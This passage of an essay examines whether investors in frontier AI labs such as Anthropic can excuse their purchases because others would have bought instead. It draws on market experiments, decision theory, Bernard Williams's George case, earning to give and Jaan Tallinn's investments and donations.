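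*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports the experiment most like a share sale. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. When each person could make only one trade, the groups made 75.5% of the trades that entirely selfish people would have made. With a limit of three trades each, in a market three times the size, they made 78.3%. When anyone could make all fifteen possible trades, so that others could make any trade that a scrupulous trader declined, they made 99%.

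The last few trades were worth only €0.20, which the buyer and seller had to share. In the unrestricted market, 83% of participants tried to make them. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20.

Ziegler and colleagues also formed markets entirely from people whose scruples were close to average, and told the participants this. They still made 99.8% of the possible trades, so a few ruthless traders did not produce the earlier result by themselves. Each trader could be replaced only by others with similar scruples, so in the game the defence becomes true because people act on it.

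Ziegler and colleagues tested whether expecting others to trade leads people to trade, or whether people trade for selfish reasons and only then persuade themselves that others would have done it. They showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had gone on trading, and others figures from a session in which nobody had. Those who saw the inactive session expected nearly four fewer of the other nine to trade. Among traders whose turn it was to make the first offers, those who saw the inactive session were also 26 percentage points less likely to trade. Since the researchers decided who saw which figures, the expectation must have caused at least part of the behaviour.

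The experimental evidence is mixed on whether a social norm can stop people from using this excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) think a clear norm may limit the excuse's effect. They were more confident in their 2017 draft, which reported that people did not use the excuse at all when a norm condemned the selfish act, but did when there was no such norm. But participants in the vaccine markets knew that most people disapproved of cancelling donations, and in the unrestricted market they cancelled them anyway. This may be because the norm was weak, since they rated cancelling as only "somewhat" inappropriate on average. The norm against funding a frontier lab is probably weaker still, given how many respectable institutions do it openly.

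Hearing an excuse is sometimes enough to change what people choose. Danzer and Holzmann (2025, *Excuse My Behavior*) asked 2,369 Germans to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but emitted 156 kg less carbon dioxide. One participant in five had a choice carried out, either as a cash payment or as a donation that cut emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might, and this made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose it. The same excuse had no significant effect on whether they bought apples from New Zealand.

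These results are preliminary and the effect on flights is modest, but the people who read the excuse also expected more of the other participants to fly. An investor who uses the defence in public may likewise lead others to expect more buyers, and so make the defence more convincing to them.

### From €10 to $100 million

Nobody has run these experiments with investors in frontier labs, and the percentages won't transfer. Most of the laboratory studies used students, who anonymously weighed a few euros against a harm that was certain to follow. A fund manager handles other people's money, has a reputation to protect and can take weeks to decide, and the harm is uncertain and disputed. Reputation and time might strengthen the manager's scruples, but the profit is much larger, and managers may feel obliged to earn it for their clients. Investors also often know more than the students did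 about whether others will step in. Falk and colleagues found that participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. The researchers predicted that with accurate beliefs, almost everyone who cared only about consequences would have taken the money.

Research suggests that many investors don't think much about consequences. Florian Heeb and colleagues found in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023) that people would pay substantially more for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more for one that did more good. In *The Moral Preferences of Investors* (2022), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people valued shares in companies that gave to charity, but found no sign that they cared whether their own purchase caused the giving.

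Investors like these don't want to be complicit, so replaceability gives them no reason to buy. In the game above, they would refuse even if the other 599 had all ordered. If enough investors did this, the remaining orders would not fill the round, and investors who care about consequences would have a reason to refuse too. But someone who mainly wants to avoid complicity may be satisfied with a fund that excludes the labs, and never ask whether excluding them has any effect.

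### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Tallinn often hears that someone so worried about AI should not invest in it. He thinks his critics are wrong to assume that AI would arrive much later without his money. But he has granted that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, and he cited Dai's refusal to back Anthropic as an example.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, you should choose as though you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do. If 500 other investors reason exactly as you do, you should compare what happens if all of you buy with what happens if none of you do.

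Dai, who invented a closely related theory, did not want his refusal explained this way. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess was that different people's choices have hardly any of the logical connection the theory needs.

Tallinn answered that he had used the term loosely. He meant that people should think about policies and how they would apply to others like themselves, and he thought he and Dai were plausibly alike in the relevant way. Dai suspected that the group whose choices are really correlated with one person's is tiny, perhaps only copies of that person in other possible universes. People differ in how they feel about risk and about giving money away, in their ethics, and in how far they trust a company's founders. Another participant added that if you refuse to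 invest because of the theory, investors who have never accepted it will go on buying as before.

Dai's argument is stronger, and his and Tallinn's own choices support it. They shared many of the same fears and considered the same company at the same time, yet one invested and the other refused. Tallinn pointed out that his policy resembles Moskovitz's, but people who know each other and read the same arguments can make similar choices through ordinary influence. If Tallinn's refusal would have persuaded Moskovitz to refuse, that would count as an effect of refusing under every decision theory.

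Even if investors' choices are strongly connected, refusing might not stop a round from filling. If the investor in the invented round is effectively choosing for 300 people and all 300 refuse, the other 300 still fill the round three times over. In Anthropic's first round, by contrast, a policy shared by a few rich people worried about AI would have removed much of the money on offer, although Tallinn believes that venture funds would have replaced it.

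An investor can also ask which policy investors ought to follow without believing that their own choice affects anyone else's. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to adopt. "Fund anything that others would fund" does badly by that standard, since in the game it leads 600 people to an outcome none of them wanted. Falk and colleagues estimated that about 14% of their participants refused the money whatever they expected the others to do. But an investor who follows a good rule alone gives up the profit, and the lab still raises its $10 billion. It is also unclear whether refusing is the best rule for worried investors. Tallinn's policy is to invest and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

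### How the outcome could change

A social norm against funding dangerous labs would work by reducing the number of investors ready to replace those who refuse. In the hypothetical round, the first 500 refusals cost the lab nothing, and each one after that costs it $100 million. A campaign could therefore persuade 80% of the investors without reducing the lab's funding, and seem to have failed when the next refusal would start to reduce it. The campaign would depend on people willing to refuse before refusals affected the lab's funding.

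With a conditional pledge, no investor has to go first. Each promises not to invest if enough others sign, and can keep investing until then. Some American states have similarly agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states that have joined hold enough electoral votes to decide the election. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of slowing down AI development.

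Whether the pledge works depends on how many signatures trigger it. If it takes effect at 501, at most 99 buyers remain. Any signer who broke the pledge would give the lab $100 million it could not otherwise raise, so investors with the preferences in the game would keep their word without anyone forcing them. If the pledge takes effect at 300, the signers give up their profits and the lab still fills its round.

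Organisers would struggle to choose the number because they can't see the order book or tell how much of it is padding. The lab could also cut its price to attract new buyers, so the queue might grow as investors signed. Lawyers would have to check whether an agreement among investors not to buy broke competition law. A pledge would be easier to design for a sale like OpenAI's in late 2026, which had few or no spare buyers, but in such a sale an investor who refuses alone already makes a difference.

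Regulation can change the outcome even if no investor promises anything. Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can trade, because people kept more of their scruples when others couldn't take over their trades. Such a limit would do little in the invented round, where each investor is already limited to $100 million and 500 are still waiting. They also warn that cap-and-trade schemes may discourage restraint by making people replaceable. A share sale of fixed size may discourage it for the same reason.

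Excluding the most reckless investors would also do little if others would take their places. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, will end the opioid crisis. A tax on dangerous training runs, however, would reduce the return for every investor, scrupulous or not, and a legal limit on what a lab may build would apply no matter who owned the shares. An investor who buys only because others would has little reason to oppose such a limit, since it would stop the others too. If that investor lobbies against it, replaceability was probably not the real reason for buying.

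## Is it better that a scrupulous investor holds the stake?

The replaceability defence excuses a purchase on the grounds that it changed nothing. Some worried investors go further and say that theirs made things better, because they took a place that a less scrupulous investor would have filled. This claim is meant to justify the purchase, not just excuse it.

The plain defence works best if the replacement would have been exactly like the investor, but the stronger claim requires the replacement to be worse. An investor can make both claims only by arguing that someone else would have supplied the same $100 million but would have done less good with the shares.

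### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams's story about George includes the stronger claim. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* recounts, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. When George objects, the older man says that he isn't keen on it either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

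Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* says that utilitarians, who think we should do whatever has the best results overall, would want George to accept the job, because the research would go more slowly and his family would have an income. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer and objected to how easily utilitarians reach it.

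Williams's objection was about integrity. He argued that people have projects and commitments, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) illustrates with a father who is committed to caring for his own son, not for children in general. George's opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment of this kind. Utilitarianism treats it as one preference among many, so it can require George to spend his life making these weapons because someone else would make them more eagerly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theories from alienating people from their deepest values.

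The objection is weaker against some investors than against George. He would spend every working day on something he opposes, while a shareholder may only have to sign a few documents. An investor committed above all to preventing an AI catastrophe might even see buying the shares as part of that work. Tallinn apparently did, while Wei Dai refused to invest out of much the same concern. Integrity could give Dai a reason to refuse even if he were certain that a worse investor would take his place.

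George also differs from an investor because he would hold the research back by doing it less eagerly than his rival. A scrupulous investor's $100 million buys as many chips as anyone else's, so any improvement has to come from what the investor does with the profits or with their influence over the lab.

### Earning money to give away

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for using the profits. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), he argued that people who want to do good should often take a lucrative job and donate much of their pay instead of working for a charity. He extended the argument to some morally controversial careers.

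MacAskill gave four reasons why a banker who donates may do more good than a charity worker. A banker may earn enough to pay several charity workers. Donations can go to the best cause anywhere, while a charity worker can help only where there is a suitable job. If the evidence changes, a donor can switch causes more easily than a worker can retrain. Finally, if the banker had taken a charity job instead, they would have displaced an applicant who was probably almost as good, and the bank would have hired someone who would probably have donated much less.

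MacAskill accepted that his argument leaned towards consequentialism, but replied that every moral theory should give weight to making a difference. He also considered objections based on harm and on integrity. Few people would excuse a hired killer for giving his fee to a hospital, which shows why the objection based on harm matters.

A Wall Street veteran quoted in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a philosophy institute, said that everyone who turned mortgages into securities would have to donate more than they had ever made to undo the harm they had caused. That is a good argument against the industry, but a weaker one against an individual banker whom the bank could easily have replaced. Most of the harm would have happened without that banker, but perhaps none of the banker's donations would have been made.

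However, people who are good at a job are often hard to replace. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, made this point in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which moderated the charity's earlier claims and advised anyone who relied on replaceability to do a much more detailed analysis first. This correction matters less for investors who supply only cash, because one investor's cash is as useful as another's.

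### Tallinn's strategy

Tallinn has tried to do good as an AI investor for well over a decade. He made his fortune from Skype, backed DeepMind early and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reported that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said.

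He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety and led Anthropic's first funding round, though he worried that another competitor would speed up the race, which he called "proliferation".

By 2023 Tallinn thought his plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had petitioned the industry to pause its most advanced work for six months, but Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn complained that the labs avoided acting publicly on concerns they held in private. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab and believed it had delayed releasing its Claude chatbot for safety reasons, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems.

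He kept investing. In 2024 he told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu that he bought into AI companies to have a voice and to displace investors who don't care. He said he was always a small investor because he tried not to accelerate the companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with his having led Anthropic's first round. Investing small amounts also makes the strategy difficult to carry out, since a stake too small to speed up a lab is usually too small to give its owner much of a voice.

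In 2025 Tallinn relied more on his donations to defend his investments. He still argued that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, but he added that he gives more when he is richer, and that AI safety needs more money if AI advances quickly. Donors call investing on this basis mission hedging. Suppose AI shares triple in value if progress is fast and halve if it is slow. An investor with $100 million of them would have $300 million to give in the fast case and $50 million in the slow one, while someone holding cash would have $100 million either way.

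Tallinn conceded that the hedge works badly if catastrophe is very close, because he can't give away the value of his shares until he can sell them. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said that about half of his philanthropy didn't appear in its list. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is now worth about $18 billion. Doubling the 2024 figure to allow for the unlisted giving makes $82 million, which is less than 0.5% of that stake. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic was worth far less in 2024 and its shares were hard to sell. What he gives away once he can sell freely will be a much better test.

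### Would the next investor have been worse?

Most professional investors seem indifferent to the danger. Peck (2026) asked several market professionals about it in September, the week Anthropic's staff aired their fears, in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. An analyst at the rating agency S&P said that whether a company might end civilization doesn't usually come up in meetings. The head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could even be good for sales, because governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves. A chief investment officer worried more about an ordinary software failure.

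These are only a few interviews, and Peck also quoted Kedrosky's view that investors are "all over the map". But Tallinn has noticed the same attitude among venture capitalists. He said they almost never ask whether a start-up outside AI might do more harm than good, and he thinks this habit is the main reason so many of them dismiss the risk from AI.

An investor displaces whoever was next in line, though, and that person may not be a typical investor. If Tallinn had refused in 2021, Anthropic's founders, who were apparently wary of venture funds, might have asked another donor who was equally worried about AI. In that case, Tallinn's investment displaced an investor as scrupulous as he was.

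Tallinn has a better case if a venture fund would have taken his place. A fund might have pushed Anthropic to release products sooner, much as George's rival would have pushed the weapons research along. Tallinn could then have done some good by not pushing. This argument hardly applies to Anthropic's listing in 2026. The next buyer was probably a fund that wanted more shares than the banks would give it. Its indifference would not have affected what Anthropic built, because it would have had too few votes.

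### Where does the displaced investor go?

George's rival may still work on chemical weapons by joining another laboratory and taking the place of a third chemist, who then looks for work elsewhere. Benjamin Todd, the other co-founder of 80,000 Hours, called this the "Iteration Effect". He argued in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) that we have to consider every step in such a chain, not just compare one person with their immediate replacement.

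Displaced investors move on in the same way, and their attitudes matter as well as their money. If a fund that loses its place at Anthropic to a more scrupulous investor buys into a rival lab, the rival gains the shareholder Anthropic would have had. The rival may also have more cash, if its round would otherwise have gone unfilled. If the rival is the more reckless of the two labs, the swap could make things worse. The scrupulous investor clearly reduces the amount of money that indifferent investors put into the industry only if one of the investors displaced along the way puts their money into something other than AI.

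Changing a lab's owners also doesn't reduce the harm of having another lab. Tallinn said in 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safer. By Tallinn's account, this stopped working once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, joined the race. Tallinn had funded both DeepMind and Anthropic. If other investors would have got Anthropic started without him, he isn't to blame for the extra competitor, but his being a better owner didn't undo the damage to Hassabis's plan.

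### What influence does the stake buy?

Many investors in Anthropic have had no vote, because they held non-voting shares or invested through a pooled vehicle whose manager voted for them. Tallinn turned down a seat on the board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Semafor reported that he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, to join instead.

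Tallinn's informal influence seems to have been modest. When Hsu asked him in 2024 whether he went to Anthropic's offices and told Amodei to stop, he said he didn't try because it wouldn't work. In April 2026, in the interview *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, he told Hsu that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from abroad. Anthropic had just held back a powerful model called Mythos. Tallinn praised this as the first serious example of a lab restraining itself, but said he had played no direct part in the decision.

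In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025), Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp study when responsible investors can do better than this. Their model has a company that can choose between a clean method and a more profitable dirty one. They assume that profit-seeking investors will supply as much money as the company wants at the going rate, so any investor is fully replaceable. A responsible fund can still change the company's choice, but only if it accepts a lower return in exchange for the cleaner method and judges each investment by what the company would have done without the fund's money.

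For example, suppose an extra month of safety testing would cost the owners of the invented lab $40 million. The lab won't agree to the testing in exchange for the investor's $100 million, because 500 other investors are offering the same sum with no conditions. But if the investor pays $150 million for shares worth $100 million, on condition that the lab does the testing, the owners come out $10 million ahead, however many other investors are waiting. The investor has in effect spent $50 million on safety testing, and the other $100 million bought only shares.

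Few self-described scrupulous investors pay extra for their shares to cover the cost of safety reforms. Tallinn doesn't think he paid more for his Anthropic shares than a venture fund would have. Paying extra also works only for fairly cheap reforms. An investor with $100 million could cover at most 1% of a safety measure that would cost the lab $10 billion.

Oehmke and Opp found that when a company is short of money, the best approach is to help it expand using the clean method. Ordinary and responsible investors then achieve more together than either would alone. This approach is less attractive in AI, because a careful lab that grows faster may still be dangerous.

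Daniel Green and Benjamin Roth, in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (2025), distinguish investors who want to own good companies from investors who want good things to happen, whoever owns the companies. The first group tends to bid for companies that are both good and profitable, which ordinary investors would have funded anyway. The second group can do more good by backing worthwhile companies that ordinary investors would underfund. Green and Roth identify strategies that beat the usual ones on both social impact and financial return, partly because investors who avoid popular companies don't have to outbid others. For example, someone worried about AI might do more good by funding a small company that tests models for dangerous behaviour than by buying shares in the lab that makes them.

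The easier an investor is to replace, the less influence their money buys. In the invented round, the lab can ignore any condition the investor sets. OpenAI would have found it harder to ignore an investor who offered $1 billion for its unfilled round in late 2026 and asked for outside evaluators in return. But OpenAI could not quickly have raised most of that $1 billion elsewhere, and the money would have paid for more computing as well as the evaluators' visits. An investor who pays the ordinary price can't expect much credit for influencing the lab while also claiming that the lab didn't need the money.

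### Can a shareholder stay candid?

In early December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people failed to keep AI under control. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build more AI, and that "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He called for a moratorium on training new models, which goes further than binding rules on how labs train them. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) added that he would let people keep using existing models in the meantime. He also approved of the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

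This is good evidence that a large shareholder can speak against a company's plans, especially since Anthropic had told investors that it would lose to its rivals without using AI to build better AI. It is less clear that Tallinn was speaking against his own financial interest. Under a moratorium that covered every lab, Anthropic could keep selling its current models without paying to train new ones. Dina noted that some critics see the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. But Tallinn had backed the six-month pause in 2023, long before he had a public share price to protect, so self-interest is not a very convincing explanation.

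Other shareholders may find it harder to be candid. A billionaire can lose most of an investment and remain rich, while an employee or small investor may have nearly all their savings in one lab. Tallinn cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it when another interviewer on Hsu's podcast asked him in April why some well-informed people dismiss the danger. Owning shares can have the same effect, which is one reason Dai gave for refusing them.

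### What would the donations have to achieve?

An investor may struggle to gain influence in an oversubscribed round, but can still donate the profits. An investor who bought $100 million of Anthropic's shares at $83 had made about $44 million more by 3 December than a harmless investment would have made. Suppose the investor gives all of that extra $44 million to safety work. The table shows how many expected deaths each $1 million donated would have to prevent to offset the harm of the investment. It again assumes, for illustration, that every extra $1 million a lab receives causes 80 expected deaths.

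| Replacement rate (r) | Extra cash for the lab | Expected deaths from the investment | Deaths each $1 million donated must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 8,000 | 182 |
| 0.9 | $10 million | 800 | 18 |
| 0.99 | $1 million | 80 | 1.8 |
| 0.9999 | $10,000 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

At r = 0.99, a dollar of safety work needs to reduce the danger by only about a fortieth as much as a dollar for the lab increases it. If the displaced buyer puts a tenth of the money into a rival's unfilled round, the donations have to prevent 20 deaths per $1 million, so a dollar of safety work has to reduce the danger by a quarter as much as a dollar for the lab increases it. Replaceability therefore helps this version of the argument, although it undermines the version about influence.

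Safety work might well meet that standard, because it has so little money. Tallinn estimated in 2026 that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and less than $1 billion on safety research. A donation of $44 million would increase safety spending by more than 4%, but would increase infrastructure spending by only about 0.004%. But Tallinn warned that many advances in technical safety research have helped labs build more capable models. A donation that funded such advances could add to the harm it was meant to offset.

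The $44 million figure also relies on hindsight. If a share's price already reflects its prospects, a buyer has no reason to expect a better return from it than from other equally risky investments, and so can't count on having more to give away. The exception is a sale priced below what the market will pay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 17% on their first day, which would have earned about $17 million on a $100 million purchase. The low price also produced the excess orders, so investors may have the most to donate after the sales in which they are easiest to replace.

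A promise to donate is worth less than a donation, because the money may never reach a charity. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX supplied most of the money in Anthropic's second funding round, had also taken up MacAskill's idea of earning money to give it away. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers, and the proceeds from the Anthropic shares went to FTX's creditors, not to charity. An investor can make a promise more credible by putting the shares in a charitable foundation immediately after buying them.

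Now that Anthropic is listed, people who want to use its profits for charity can buy shares from other shareholders without giving the company any money. They miss the discount on new shares, but they get the same hedge against fast progress in AI. Tallinn did not have this option in 2021. A scrupulous investor who insists on buying new shares today must show that the discount will pay for enough extra safety work to justify what the purchase adds to the lab's budget.
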